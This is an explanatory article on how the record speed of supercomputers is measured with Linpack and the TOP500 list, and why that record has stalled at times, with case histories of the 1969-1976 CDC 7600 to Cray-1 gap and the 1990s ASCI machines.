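# Pauses in the growth of supercomputer performance, and what they mean for computing forecasts

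## How the record for the fastest computer is measured

A supercomputer is a computer built to do scientific calculations as fast as the technology of its time allows. Governments pay for most of the largest, and researchers use them for weather and climate models, physics, engineering and nuclear weapons maintenance. Since June 1993, a small group of computer scientists has ranked the 500 fastest twice a year in the TOP500 list. The first leader, a machine at Los Alamos in New Mexico, did 59.7 billion calculations a second. LineShine, the machine in Shenzhen that led the list in November 2026, does 2.198 billion billion, about 37 million times as many. The top speed grew by an average factor of 1.7 a year over those 33 years.

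The record speed has not grown evenly. A new machine takes the lead, keeps it for months or years and then loses it to another. Japan's Earth Simulator held the lead from June 2002 until November 2004, and China's Tianhe-2 held it from June 2013 until June 2016. Anyone who extends the trend, as many AI forecasters do, has to decide whether a long lead means that progress has stalled or only that one machine was ahead of the trend.

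### FLOPS and the Linpack test

The unit of speed is FLOPS, floating-point operations per second. A floating-point number is a computer's form of scientific notation, with digits and an exponent, so the same format can represent very large and very small numbers. One operation is an addition or a multiplication of two such numbers. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* specifies 64-bit numbers, a format called double precision that is accurate to about 16 decimal digits. AI mostly uses 16 bits or fewer, so its speeds are not directly comparable. A gigaflop is 10^9 FLOPS, a teraflop 10^12, a petaflop 10^15 and an exaflop 10^18.

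How many operations a machine completes in a second depends on the job, so every machine on the list has to do the same one. That job is Linpack, a benchmark that times how long a machine takes to solve a large, dense set of linear equations, Ax = b. Here A is an n-by-n table of random numbers, b is a known column of numbers, and x is the column of unknowns. "Dense" means that almost every unknown appears in every equation. The machine eliminates the unknowns one after another, much as pupils do by hand, using LU factorization with partial pivoting, which swaps rows to avoid dividing by very small numbers. It then works backwards to find x.

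The number of operations is calculated from n, the number of equations, rather than counted during the run. The method needs about (2/3)n³ operations, plus a much smaller number that grows as n², and the measured speed is this total divided by the running time. TOP500 lists n = 1,075,200 for the Earth Simulator, which gives 8.3 × 10^17 operations. At the measured speed of 35.86 teraflops, the run took almost six and a half hours. TOP500's *CM-5/1024* lists 52,224 equations for the Los Alamos machine of 1993, a CM-5 made by Thinking Machines, and its run comes to about 26 minutes.

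Owners choose n, and a larger n usually gives a higher score. The amount of data stored grows as n² while the arithmetic grows as n³, so in a larger problem each number fetched from memory is used in more arithmetic and the processors spend less time waiting. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* lets owners tune the software but forbids some shortcuts. It excludes Strassen's method, which multiplies matrices with fewer operations than the ordinary way, because the formula for the total would count arithmetic the machine had not done. It also excludes programs that solve the equations roughly in low precision and then refine the answer.

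### Measured speed and peak speed

Peak speed is the number of processors, times the cycles each completes per second, times the operations each can finish per cycle, so it can be calculated without running a test. TOP500 gives the example of an Intel Itanium 2 chip at 1.5 gigahertz, which can finish four operations per cycle and so has a peak of 6 gigaflops. No program can exceed the peak, and most fall far short of it.

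The November 1998 list shows a good reason to rank computers by measured speed. TOP500 (1998) gave ASCI Blue Mountain, a machine at Los Alamos, a peak of 3.07 teraflops, well above the 1.83 of the top-ranked machine, ASCI Red at Sandia National Laboratories. But on the Linpack benchmark, Blue Mountain reached 0.69 teraflops and ASCI Red reached 1.34. A year later, TOP500 (1999) listed Blue Mountain with the same 6,144 processors and the same peak, but its measured speed had risen to 1.61 teraflops. Some of the growth in measured speed therefore comes from people making better use of machines they already have.

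Record machines reach different shares of their peak speed. The share was 46 percent for the CM-5, 88 percent for the Earth Simulator and, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), about 80 percent for LineShine. A history that mixes peak and measured speeds can therefore show a false jump of nearly twofold, or hide a real one.

### The TOP500 and its rules

The TOP500 list grew out of statistics that Hans Meuer, of the University of Mannheim, had presented at a yearly supercomputing conference since the mid-1980s. Those statistics counted machines, which worked while only a handful of firms, such as Cray, Fujitsu and NEC, made supercomputers. By 1990 there were small, cheap models and new designs with hundreds of processors, so a simple count no longer meant much. *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015) explains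 that the list's editors chose Linpack because it had by far the most published results, whereas its main rival could have ranked no more than 40 percent of the systems. The editors insisted on measured values to keep out "outlandish" estimates for machines that did not work reliably or did not exist.

Owners and manufacturers submit results to TOP500. For the November 2026 list, TOP500 set a deadline of 24 October for new machines and required owners to have them installed by 1 November. The editors check a random sample of results with the sites and exclude any machine built mainly to score well on Linpack. Because the list comes out only in June and November, dates in the record are accurate only to within about half a year, which matters when a pause lasts only two years.

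Critics have complained from the start that Linpack resembles little of what scientists run. It mainly tests the processors, tests the network between them less, and hardly tests the memory. In response, Strohmaier and colleagues looked at winners of the Gordon Bell Prize, a yearly award for outstanding scientific programs on large machines. They compared the speed of each winning program from 1993 to 2014 with the Linpack speed of that November's fastest machine. The winners' speeds grew by a factor of 1.85 a year and the Linpack record by 1.89. They also reported a correlation of 0.99 between the logarithms of the two series, but this is weaker evidence than the similar growth rates, since any two quantities that grow exponentially for two decades will correlate closely. In single years, the prize-winning program ran at anything from 14 to 160 percent of the Linpack record, so although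 Linpack tracks growth over a decade fairly well, it is a poor guide to how two machines compare on a given job.

### The record holders since 1993

The record is the highest measured speed reported up to a given date. Twenty-two machines have held it on the TOP500, one of them twice.

| First list in the lead | Machine | Site | Measured speed on that list | Main later rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
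| June 1993 | CM-5 | Los Alamos, US | 59.7 gigaflops | |
| Nov 1993 | Numerical Wind Tunnel | National Aerospace Laboratory, Japan | 124.0 gigaflops | |
| June 1994 | Paragon XP/S 140 | Sandia, US | 143.4 gigaflops | |
| Nov 1994 | Numerical Wind Tunnel, again | National Aerospace Laboratory, Japan | 170.0 gigaflops | |
| June 1996 | SR2201 | University of Tokyo, Japan | 220.4 gigaflops | |
| Nov 1996 | CP-PACS | University of Tsukuba, Japan | 368.2 gigaflops | |
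| June 1997 | ASCI Red | Sandia, US | 1.068 teraflops | 1.338 (Nov 1997), 2.121 (June 1999), 2.379 (Nov 1999) |
| Nov 2000 | ASCI White | Livermore, US | 4.938 teraflops | 7.226 (June 2001) |
| June 2002 | Earth Simulator | Yokohama, Japan | 35.86 teraflops | |
| Nov 2004 | Blue Gene/L | IBM, then Livermore, US | 70.72 teraflops | 136.8 (June 2005), 280.6 (Nov 2005), 478.2 (Nov 2007) |
| June 2008 | Roadrunner | Los Alamos, US | 1.026 petaflops | 1.105 (Nov 2008) |
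| Nov 2009 | Jaguar | Oak Ridge, US | 1.759 petaflops | |
| Nov 2010 | Tianhe-1A | Tianjin, China | 2.566 petaflops | |
| June 2011 | K computer | Kobe, Japan | 8.16 petaflops | 10.51 (Nov 2011) |
| June 2012 | Sequoia | Livermore, US | 16.32 petaflops | |
| Nov 2012 | Titan | Oak Ridge, US | 17.59 petaflops | |
| June 2013 | Tianhe-2 | Guangzhou, China | 33.86 petaflops | |
| June 2016 | Sunway TaihuLight | Wuxi, China | 93.01 petaflops | |
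| June 2018 | Summit | Oak Ridge, US | 122.3 petaflops | 143.5 (Nov 2018), 148.6 (2019) |
| June 2020 | Fugaku | Kobe, Japan | 416 petaflops | 442.0 (Nov 2020) |
| June 2022 | Frontier | Oak Ridge, US | 1.102 exaflops | 1.194 (2023) |
| Nov 2024 | El Capitan | Livermore, US | 1.742 exaflops | 1.809 (by June 2026) |
| June 2026 | LineShine | Shenzhen, China | 2.198 exaflops | none by Nov 2026 |

Most of these dates and speeds appear in TOP500's illustrated history of its former leaders. That history has a few errors. For example, it gives the SR2201's speed as 232.4 gigaflops, but the list published at the time gives 220.4 (TOP500, 1996). It also omits the speeds of TaihuLight, Fugaku and Frontier, so the exact figures for those machines come from a secondary table, *Fastest supercomputer by year*. In the latest list (TOP500, 2026), LineShine is still first and the rest of the top ten is unchanged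 since June.

### Moore's law and the logarithmic scale

People usually compare this growth with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows by a factor of 1.41 a year. The TOP500's editors instead use a factor of 1.59, which is equivalent to doubling every 18 months, a version of the law often applied to chip speed. Until 2008, performance on the list grew faster than either rate because buyers were installing more and faster chips in each machine. Strohmaier and colleagues put the growth in those years at a factor of 1.91 a year, which means doubling in about 13 months and growing a thousandfold in under 11 years.

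These speeds span too wide a range for an ordinary chart. If LineShine's speed were a bar one metre high, the bar for Roadrunner, the first machine past a petaflop, would be half a millimetre high, and the Earth Simulator's would be shorter than the thickness of a hair. Everything before 2010 would look like a flat line, hiding any pause in growth. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so a step from 1 to 10 teraflops takes up as much height as a step from 1 to 10 petaflops. A quantity that starts at R and grows by a factor g each year reaches R·g^t after t years. Its logarithm is log R + t·log g, which plots as a straight line whose slope depends only on g.

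Steady exponential growth forms a straight line on a logarithmic chart, which makes the trend easy to see and extend. Around 2001, in *Biannual Top-500 Computer Lists Track Changing Environments For Scientific Computing*, Dongarra, Meuer and colleagues fitted straight lines to the logarithms of the speeds in the list. They found that speeds grew by a factor of about 1.8 a year at most ranks. They also wrote that a similar chart of the previous 50 years showed the peak speeds of leading machines rising about a hundredfold per decade, or by a factor of 1.58 a year.

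### Why the record moves in steps

The record is the highest speed that any machine has reached on the list so far, so it never falls, and it rises only when a single machine beats every earlier one. The other 499 machines on the list have no effect on it. The record therefore rises in steps, and it did not rise on close to half of the lists after the first. The average speed of the list changes far more smoothly, because until about 2012 some 190 of the 500 systems were new on each list and no single purchase had much effect on the average.

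Machines of this size are rare, costly and slow to arrive. The team behind CP-PACS began planning in the summer of 1991 and won government approval the next spring, and the computer took first place in November 1996. The timing of a new record therefore depends on budgets and delivery dates as well as chip technology. Blue Gene/L shows that it can depend only loosely on technology. According to TOP500's *No. 1 system from November 2004 to November 2007*, its builders doubled the size of the machine by June 2005 and doubled it again by November. The record then did not change for two years, until they enlarged the same machine again.

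New records also differ in how far they exceed the old ones. The jump is the ratio of a new record to the one it replaces. It was 1.08 when Titan overtook Sequoia in 2012 and almost 5 for the Earth Simulator, the largest jump in the history of the list.

### How long a jump should last

A flat stretch in the record may indicate either a pause or a slowdown. In a pause, the record rises little or not at all, then growth resumes at about its earlier rate, whereas in a slowdown the growth rate falls and stays lower. On a logarithmic chart, a pause is a level stretch followed by a line as steep as the old one, and a slowdown is a line that climbs less steeply from some date on. Nobody can be sure which is under way while the record is flat.

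It is possible, though, to work out how long the record ought to stand still if nothing is wrong. Suppose that the old record lies on the trend line, and that a new machine then multiplies it by J. The trend grows by a factor g each year, so after t years it has risen by g^t. It draws level with the new machine when g^t = J, and taking logarithms of both sides gives

t = ln J / ln g.

If a hypothetical machine is three times as fast as the previous record holder, and speeds grow by a factor of 1.9 a year, the trend takes ln 3 / ln 1.9 = 1.099 / 0.642, or about 1.7 years, to catch up with it. A flat record during that time only offsets the early jump. If the machine is still the fastest after three years, the trend has reached 1.9³, or 6.9 times the old record, while the actual record is still three times the old one. The shortfall is a factor of 2.3, or 1.3 years of growth. A successor seven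 times as fast as the old record would eliminate the shortfall immediately.

The expected wait for the next record depends on the assumed growth factor and on where the old record stood relative to the trend. At a factor of 1.5 a year, the same threefold jump covers 2.7 years of growth, so an analyst who believes growth has already slowed will find smaller shortfalls than one who still expects 1.9. If the old record had been a year behind the trend when the invented machine arrived, part of the jump would have gone into catching up, and the expected wait would shrink from 1.7 years to 0.7. It is therefore safer to check a pause against a line fitted through many years of records than against the previous record alone.

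### What the record leaves out

The TOP500 includes only computers whose owners choose to submit results. It can therefore miss secret machines, although some have appeared. In November 1998, second and third place went to two Cray computers whose owner was listed only as "Government", United States. The operators of Blue Waters, a large machine at the University of Illinois, declined to take part because they thought the ranking was a bad measure of useful work. Chinese centres have largely stopped submitting new systems in recent years, which is why LineShine could enter the list in first place. Most companies that build huge computers for AI do not submit Linpack results for them either.

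Unlike in Linpack, most entries of the table A are zero in many scientific problems, and the machine spends its time fetching numbers rather than multiplying them. A second benchmark, HPCG, imitates such problems. LineShine also leads the HPCG ranking, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), with 22 petaflops, which is 1 percent of its Linpack speed. TOP500's *About* warns buyers against choosing a computer by its rank and tells them to run their own tests.

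Missing machines can make the record too low, and so make a pause look longer or deeper than it was, but they cannot make it too high. Even a public result can be left out. In the mid-1990s engineers at Sandia linked two Intel Paragon computers and reached 281 gigaflops on Linpack, which Aviation Week's *SANDIA NATIONAL LABORATORIES CLAIMS* reported as a world speed record. TOP500's table of the best Linpack runs dates the result to 1994, when the fastest machine on the list reached 170 gigaflops. The linked pair never led the list. If the editors had counted it, the SR2201 would not have set a record in June 1996, and the record would have stayed flat from 1994 until CP-PACS arrived in November 1996.

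## 1969 to 1976: from the CDC 7600 to the Cray-1

The best-known pre-TOP500 pause began in 1969, when Control Data Corporation delivered its CDC 7600 to the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California. The 7600 had a peak speed of about 36 megaflops, or 36 million operations a second. No other machine clearly beat it on ordinary scientific programs until 1976, when the laboratory at Los Alamos received the first Cray-1, which most tables list at 160 megaflops. Seymour Cray designed both computers, the first for Control Data and the second for his own company.

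Peak speed rose 4.4-fold in those seven years, from 36 to 160 megaflops, or by a factor of (160/36)^(1/7) = 1.24 a year. It had grown by a factor of 1.64 a year over the previous five years, since the 7600 was 12 times as fast as Cray's previous machine, the CDC 6600 of 1964, which ran at about 3 megaflops. According to the Computer History Museum's *CDC 6600’s Five Year Reign*, no machine overtook the 6600 until the 7600 appeared. A five-year wait for a faster machine was therefore not new, but the increase after 1969 was unusually small for such a long wait.

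Dongarra and colleagues put the long-run growth of peak speeds at about a hundredfold per decade. At that rate, peak speed should have risen 25-fold in seven years, to about 900 megaflops. The Cray-1 fell short of this by a factor of 5.7, or nearly four years of growth. The timing of the 7600 explains little of this gap. A machine well ahead of the trend should hold the lead for longer, but the 7600 was only slightly ahead. It was twelve times as fast as the 6600, and five years of trend growth would have given a tenfold rise.

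Growth then picked up again, with peak speeds rising by a factor of about 1.48 a year between the Cray-1 and the CM-5, which led the first TOP500 list in 1993. The years from 1969 to 1976 therefore look like a pause rather than the start of a slowdown, although the machines of the 1980s did not catch up with the earlier trend.

### Three successors that fell short

Control Data had meant to replace the 7600 much sooner, with another of Cray's designs, the CDC 8600. The IT History Society dates the start of the work to 1968 and gives the goal as about ten times the speed of the 7600. The 8600 was to have four processors, each about two and a half times as fast as a 7600. Cray packed individual transistors into thick modules of 18 circuit boards, which proved very unreliable. By 1971 Control Data was short of cash. Cray left in 1972 to found Cray Research, and Control Data cancelled the 8600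 in 1974. A working 8600 in that year would have kept the record on its long-run trend, since a tenfold rise in five years is equivalent to a hundredfold rise in ten.

Daniel Slotnick, at the University of Illinois, was working on a more radical machine. His ILLIAC IV was to have 256 processing elements, all carrying out the same instruction simultaneously on different numbers. This design suits problems that require solving the same equation at every point of a grid. The goal was a gigaflop, about 28 times the peak of the 7600. MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, attributes the project's delays partly to suppliers who failed to produce the integrated circuits and partly to antiwar protests on the campus, which included a firebombing in 1970. Only 64 of the 256 elements went into service, at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, which received them in 1972.

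Control Data's STAR-100 began as a request from Livermore in the 1960s for a machine with a new structure. The Atomic Energy Commission, which paid for the laboratory's computers, offered to lease the finished machine but not to fund its development. Livermore's staff preferred a design by Slotnick, then at Westinghouse, but Westinghouse would not take the financial risk, so Control Data won the contract. According to the IT History Society's *CDC STAR-100*, the number in the name is the design speed, 100 megaflops. The machine was running by 1973 or 1974, depending on the account.

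The STAR-100 was a vector processor, built to apply one instruction to a long row of numbers. The arithmetic unit of such a machine works like an assembly line: the first result takes many clock cycles, and the rest follow quickly. Suppose starting up takes 100 cycles and each number then takes one more. A row of 1,000 numbers takes 1,100 cycles, which is 91 percent of full speed, but a row of ten takes 110 cycles, which is 9 percent.

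Control Data's designers had no clearance to see Livermore's secret weapons programs, so the laboratory declassified a fragment of its main program and used it as the contract test. The STAR-100 ran the fragment seven times as fast as the 7600, better than the contract required. But the fragment had no data-dependent branches, points where a program chooses its next step based on a result it has just computed. Many of the real programs had plenty of branches, and at each one the STAR-100 had to empty its pipeline of partly finished operations before going on. Livermore staff told MacKenzie that the machine "met our specifications, but not our expectations," and he found that the laboratory got only 12 of its several hundred weapons programs to run successfully on it.

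Over the years, programmers rewrote some of the programs to suit the STAR-100. They could have rewritten more, but the programs relied on approximations that weapons designers had checked against real nuclear explosions, and new approximations would have needed new tests. Los Alamos refused to buy a STAR-100.

Electronic components kept improving throughout this period. According to MacKenzie, the switching delay of a logic gate fell from around a microsecond in the early 1950s to around a nanosecond in the mid-1970s. The pause came instead from the failure of a few large projects, at a time when very few companies were attempting any. The National Research Council's *Getting Up to Speed* (2005), a history and policy study of American supercomputing, describes how Control Data and then Cray Research dominated the industry while IBM retreated to its more profitable business machines. American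 makers had no serious foreign rivals until the 1980s. When Control Data's plans went wrong, no other company had a faster machine ready.

### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, had pointed out in 1967 why a machine like the STAR-100 might disappoint. Take a program that runs for one hour on an old computer, and let p be the share of that hour spent on work that a new computer does k times as fast. If the new computer does the rest no faster, the program now takes (1 − p) + p/k hours, and the overall speedup is

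S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k).

If 80 percent of a one-hour program runs ten times faster, the new running time is 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 hours, so the program runs about 3.6 times faster overall. The remaining 20 percent now takes up most of the running time. Even if the 80 percent took no time, the program would run only five times faster. To get a ninefold speedup from a tenfold faster vector unit, programmers would have to move almost 99 percent of the work onto it.

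This version of the law assumes that the remaining work runs at its old speed. That work is called scalar, meaning that it handles one number at a time. *The CDC Cyber 205*, an account of the STAR-100's successor, lists poor scalar speed among the main complaints about the STAR-100, along with the long start-up time for vectors. If a new machine runs scalar work at r times the old speed, the formula becomes

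S = 1 / ((1 − p)/r + p/k).

If r = 0.5 and the other numbers stay the same, the speedup falls from 3.6 to 2.1. A program that spent only half its time on vector work would run slightly slower than on the old machine.

According to the National Research Council, many experts in the early 1980s expected the same law to limit the gain from adding processors to a factor of tens or low hundreds. They underestimated how much the share p can change. *Computer History*, a survey on a personal website, gives the usual reply that the share of the work that cannot be split up shrinks when people run larger problems.

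### How the Cray-1 answered the problem

The Cray-1 was also a vector processor, but it was fast at scalar work too. Its clock ran at 80 million cycles a second, against 36 million for the 7600. Signals take time to travel along wires, so Cray arranged the machine as a small cylinder to keep the wires short. The tightly packed circuits produced about four times as much heat per cubic inch as those in the 7600. *The CRAY-1 Computer System* (Russell, 1978) reports that a contractor needed a year and a half of trial and error to make the first good cooling bar.

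For vector work, Cray added eight vector registers, small, very fast stores that each held 64 numbers. The STAR-100 streamed its rows of numbers from main memory and back, which made every operation slow to start. The Cray-1 could load a row into a register and use it several times. It could also pass results straight from one arithmetic unit to the next, a technique called chaining. When the machine computed A × B + C for a whole row, the adding unit could start as soon as the first product was ready.

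Russell compared the row lengths at which vector instructions became as fast as scalar ones. Rows had to contain 100 numbers or more on the STAR-100 and a similar machine from Texas Instruments, the Advanced Scientific Computer, but only two to four on the Cray-1. The STAR-100 also required the numbers in a row to be adjacent in memory, whereas the Cray-1 could read them at any regular spacing, so it handled the columns of a table as easily as the rows. Russell worked for Cray Research, but government tests support the main point.

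Those tests took place at Los Alamos in 1976. After bad experiences with similar computers, officials insisted on trying a machine before buying it. Control Data also responded to their invitation, but its new machine would not be ready for another year and a half. The Cray-1 had no compiler yet, so staff could not run their existing programs on it. Instead, they took short pieces of code, wrote the best version they could for each computer by hand, and timed both. Keller (1976), in *CRAY-I Evaluation*, reports that the Cray-1 was at least twice as fast as the 7600 on scalar work. On vector work it was 3.3 times as fast for rows of 20 numbers, 4.5 times for rows of 100 and 5.1 times for rows of 500.

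The second formula shows how much the scalar speed mattered. The table below gives the speedup of a whole program over the 7600 for three machines. The first two are hypothetical. The third has the speeds that Los Alamos measured for the Cray-1 on rows of 100, with scalar work at exactly twice the 7600's speed.

| Share of old running time that suits vectors | Vectors 10 times as fast, scalar unchanged | Vectors 10 times as fast, scalar half as fast | Cray-1: vectors 4.5 times as fast, scalar twice as fast |
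|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| 50 percent | 1.8 | 0.95 | 2.8 |
| 80 percent | 3.6 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 95 percent | 6.9 | 5.1 | 4.2 |

On a program that was 80 percent vector work, the Cray-1 could match the first hypothetical machine with less than half its vector speed, and it did better on programs less suited to vectors. Few programs of the time were well suited to vectors, and none of those that Los Alamos planned to move to the Cray-1 had yet been converted to use them.

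### How far to trust the speeds

The Los Alamos tests also provide a check on the growth rate. A twofold rise in seven years is a factor of 1.10 a year, and a 5.1-fold rise is 1.26 a year. Peak speeds gave 1.24, close to the top of that range, so the pause may have been deeper for scalar work than the usual figures suggest. The tests cover only short pieces of carefully tuned code and exclude the time spent reading and writing data, but they used the same calculations on both machines.

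Most other speeds from this era have a weaker basis. The 7600's figure of 36 megaflops is its clock rate, which assumes it finished one operation every cycle. The contract test for the STAR-100 suggests that the 7600's actual speed could be much lower. If the STAR-100 ran the test seven times as fast as the 7600 and could not exceed 100 megaflops, the 7600 managed at most 14. The Cray-1's 160 megaflops assumes two operations per cycle, but Russell cites benchmarks in which it sustained 138 and reached 250 in short bursts. There are no Linpack results from these years because the benchmark dates only from 1979.

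The published speeds of many computers from the 1950s to 1970s are estimates from formulas. The most widely used formula, Kenneth Knight's, combines about 30 characteristics of a machine, such as the time it took to add or multiply, and weights them to represent typical scientific or commercial work. The Shape of Code's *relative performance of computers from the 1950s 60s 70s* (2023) plots the results of several formulas against each other and finds roughly straight lines on logarithmic scales. The formulas therefore tend to agree on which machines were faster, though they could share the same errors.

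The length of the pause also depends on which machines count. If the STAR-100 is included at its design speed of 100 megaflops, the record stands still for five years instead of seven, then rises again two years later with the Cray-1. The growth factor from 1969 to 1976 is still 1.24, because the first and last machines are the same. Including ILLIAC IV makes more difference. It had 64 elements, a quarter of the number planned, which in theory should have reached 250 megaflops. At that speed, it would have raised the record in 1972, the Cray-1 would never have held it, and the next rise would have come around 1980 with Control Data's 400-megaflop Cyber 205. The pause would have moved to the later 1970s and lasted a year longer.

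The economist Kenneth Flamm collected speeds for the leading computers of these decades in *Creating the Computer* (1988). The National Research Council reproduces his chart, mainly to show that the speed gap between the fastest computers and small, high-volume ones grew from less than tenfold in the early 1950s to more than ten-thousandfold by the early 1970s. The council gives no growth rate for 1969 to 1976. Its figure of about 80 percent a year is for the average TOP500 machine from 1993 to 2004, so it does not measure this pause.

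Many long-run comparisons leave out the pause because they begin with the Cray-1, the machine that ended it. The Next Platform's *Driving HPC Performance Up Is Easier Than Keeping The Spending Constant*, for example, starts with a Cray-1 from 1977 and omits the other machines of that decade. This choice slightly raises the measured growth rate, even over five decades. Peak speeds grew by a factor of about 1.60 a year from the Cray-1 to LineShine in 2026, compared with 1.55 when the starting point is the 7600.

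## The 1990s: the Numerical Wind Tunnel and ASCI Red

The TOP500 record first stopped rising in November 1994, less than a year and a half after the list began. Japan's Numerical Wind Tunnel reached 170 gigaflops that month, and no machine on the list beat it until June 1996. The record stopped rising again in November 1997, when Sandia's ASCI Red reached 1.338 teraflops. It rose in June 1999, after Sandia had replaced ASCI Red's processors with faster ones, but no other machine took the lead until ASCI White in November 2000.

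Both flat stretches lasted 19 months, but they differ in how far the record fell below its trend. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the record on the 18 lists from June 1993 to November 2001 corresponds to growth by a factor of 1.75 a year. The table compares the record with that line.

| List | Record (gigaflops) | Fitted line (gigaflops) | Record as a share of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
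| Nov 1994 | 170 | 156 | 109 percent |
| Nov 1995 | 170 | 273 | 62 percent |
| June 1996 | 220 | 361 | 61 percent |
| Nov 1996 | 368 | 478 | 77 percent |
| June 1997 | 1,068 | 633 | 169 percent |
| Nov 1998 | 1,338 | 1,470 | 91 percent |
| June 1999 | 2,121 | 1,947 | 109 percent |
| June 2000 | 2,379 | 3,413 | 70 percent |
| Nov 2000 | 4,938 | 4,520 | 109 percent |

The Numerical Wind Tunnel was only 1.19 times as fast as the machine it replaced, so it started with almost no lead over the trend line. By June 1996 the record was more than ten months behind the line, even though Hitachi's SR2201 had just raised it. ASCI Red started far above the line, and a year after its record stopped rising it was only two months behind, so that flat stretch was mostly the trend catching up with an early jump. By June 2000, when the upgraded ASCI Red had also stopped improving, the record was nearly eight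 months behind.

### The Numerical Wind Tunnel and CP-PACS

Japan's National Aerospace Laboratory built the Numerical Wind Tunnel with Fujitsu to simulate airflow around aircraft. According to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Numerical Wind Tunnel*, the laboratory wanted more than 100 times the speed of its previous machine, enough to finish a calculation with a million grid points in ten minutes. The designers linked 166 vector processors, each with its own memory and a peak speed of 1.7 gigaflops, through a switch that let any processor exchange data with any other.

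The exact record speed in these years is uncertain. TOP500's *No. 1 system in November 1993 and November 1994 to December 1995* attributes the rise from 124 to 170 gigaflops to an upgrade from 140 to 167 processors, but TOP500 lists 140 processors at both speeds. TOP500 also gives a speed of 227.6 gigaflops for the 166-processor version, although the June 1996 list still gave its speed as 170. If the laboratory had submitted the higher figure in time, the SR2201 would have ranked second. The pause does not depend on which runs are counted, because even the 281 gigaflops of Sandia's linked Paragons, which the list never included, would have left the record 22 percent below the fitted line in June 1996.

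Hitachi built both machines that ended the pause, the SR2201, with 1,024 processors, and CP-PACS, with 2,048. Physicists at the University of Tsukuba used CP-PACS mainly for particle physics. It closed about half of the gap in November 1996.

### The collapse of the supercomputer makers

Two American companies had taken the record in the list's first year, but both soon stopped making supercomputers for the general market. Thinking Machines, which made the CM-5, stopped producing hardware in 1994. Intel, which made the Paragon, decided in 1996 to leave the business, although it still built ASCI Red for Sandia, loosely basing its design on the Paragon. *The marketplace of high-performance computing* (Strohmaier, Dongarra and colleagues, 1999) counts 14 major makers in the early 1990s, of which only Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC and IBM survived the decade on their own.

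They blame the CM-5's failure on its complicated design. Each standard processor had four vector units attached, which was more than the company or its customers could handle. Thinking Machines had also designed the CM-5 for very large installations, so buyers of small models paid for features they did not need. Seymour Cray's new company, Cray Computer Corporation, struggled instead with gallium arsenide, which switches faster than silicon but was difficult to make into chips. Cray had left Cray Research in 1989 to build the Cray-3 from it. The company delivered one machine and never finished the next. Fujitsu used gallium arsenide successfully in the Numerical Wind Tunnel, but combined it with conventional chips.

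Demand was weak as well. The US government was the main customer for the largest machines, and after the Cold War it was trying to reduce its deficit. *Delivering Insight* (Larzelere, 2009), an official history of the nuclear laboratories' computing programme, describes a shrinking market with too many sellers and too few buyers. Strohmaier and colleagues found that the overall market still grew slowly, but the market for the very largest machines did not grow.

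Meanwhile, standard microprocessors were becoming a cheap alternative to vector processors. Supercomputer makers had to recover the cost of designing a processor from a few hundred machines at most, while makers of workstation and PC chips could spread it over millions of sales. By the early 1990s the best microprocessors were close enough in speed to make custom processors look very expensive. Cray Research, the company Cray had left, stayed with the older technology for its T-90 of 1995. With all 32 processors, it had a peak of 58 gigaflops, a quarter of the Numerical Wind Tunnel's. The T-90 sold poorly, and the workstation maker SGI bought Cray Research the next year.

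The companies that did well from microprocessors had little reason to build record machines. IBM aimed its SP series at buyers of small and medium-sized systems, many of whom wanted to run databases. This would explain why the record stalled while ordinary supercomputers kept getting faster. The explanation is uncertain, though, because the pause was short and a different delivery date for one or two Japanese machines would have changed it considerably.

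### A new buyer

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992. The Department of Energy, which looks after the warheads, decided to check their condition by simulation instead, and in 1995 it began funding the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative, or ASCI. Larzelere reports an early estimate by the Livermore laboratory that the simulations would need more than 100 teraflops. Livermore's best computer at the time ran at 13.7 gigaflops. The laboratory had to increase its computing speed by a factor of 2.4 a year to close that gap in ten years.

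The deadline came from the age of the staff and the weapons. Scientists who had worked on real tests had to check the simulations before they retired. Messina, in *The Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative*, expected about half of these scientists to have left by 2004, when more than half of the warheads would also be past their design lifetime. Computer makers would not have built such machines that soon on their own, so ASCI paid them to assemble very large systems from parts they already sold and to develop the networks and software to link thousands of processors.

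Messina gives the schedule as it stood in about 1999, with peak speeds of 1.8 teraflops in 1997, 3 in 1998, 10 in 2000, 30 in 2001 (the machine that became ASCI Q) and 100 in 2004. The table combines his dates for the first three machines with prices from Simon's *Five Trends in Supercomputing for the Next Five Years* (2002).

| Machine | Maker and laboratory | In operation | Peak (teraflops) | Hardware price | Price per peak teraflop |
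|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red | Intel, Sandia | May 1997 | 1.8 | $50 million | $27 million |
| Blue Pacific | IBM, Livermore | Sept 1998 | 3.9 | $80 million | $21 million |
| Blue Mountain | SGI, Los Alamos | Nov 1998 | 3.1 | $80 million | $26 million |
| ASCI White | IBM, Livermore | 2000 | 12.3 | $110 million | $9 million |

From ASCI Red to ASCI White, peak speed rose 6.7-fold and the price rose 2.2-fold. Speed per dollar therefore rose about threefold, and on a logarithmic scale about two-fifths of the growth in peak speed came from spending more on each machine. The prices are approximate. Route Fifty's *DOE picks Intel to Build teraflops machine* (1995) put the ASCI Red agreement at $46 million, while Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia Putting Expertise in Advanced Software Applications into Teraflops Supercomputer* put it at $55 million. Hardware was a small part of the programme's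 spending, which according to Larzelere exceeded $5.2 billion in the first decade and went mostly to researchers.

### How one buyer's timetable set the record

ASCI Red used more than 9,000 Intel Pentium Pros, which were also used in office computers and servers. Each had about one-eighth the peak speed of a Numerical Wind Tunnel processor. *The ASCI Option Red Supercomputer*, a description of the project, reports a Linpack speed of 1.06 teraflops in December 1996, just too late for that year's second TOP500 list. The machine entered the list in first place the following June, and by November 1997 it had reached 1.338 teraflops, the figure given in TOP500's *ASCI Red*.

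In June 1999 the fastest machine outside the ASCI programme was a Cray T3E owned by an unnamed US government agency. TOP500 lists its speed as 891 gigaflops, two-thirds of what ASCI Red had reached in 1997. The record could therefore rise only when ASCI installed a new machine or upgraded an old one.

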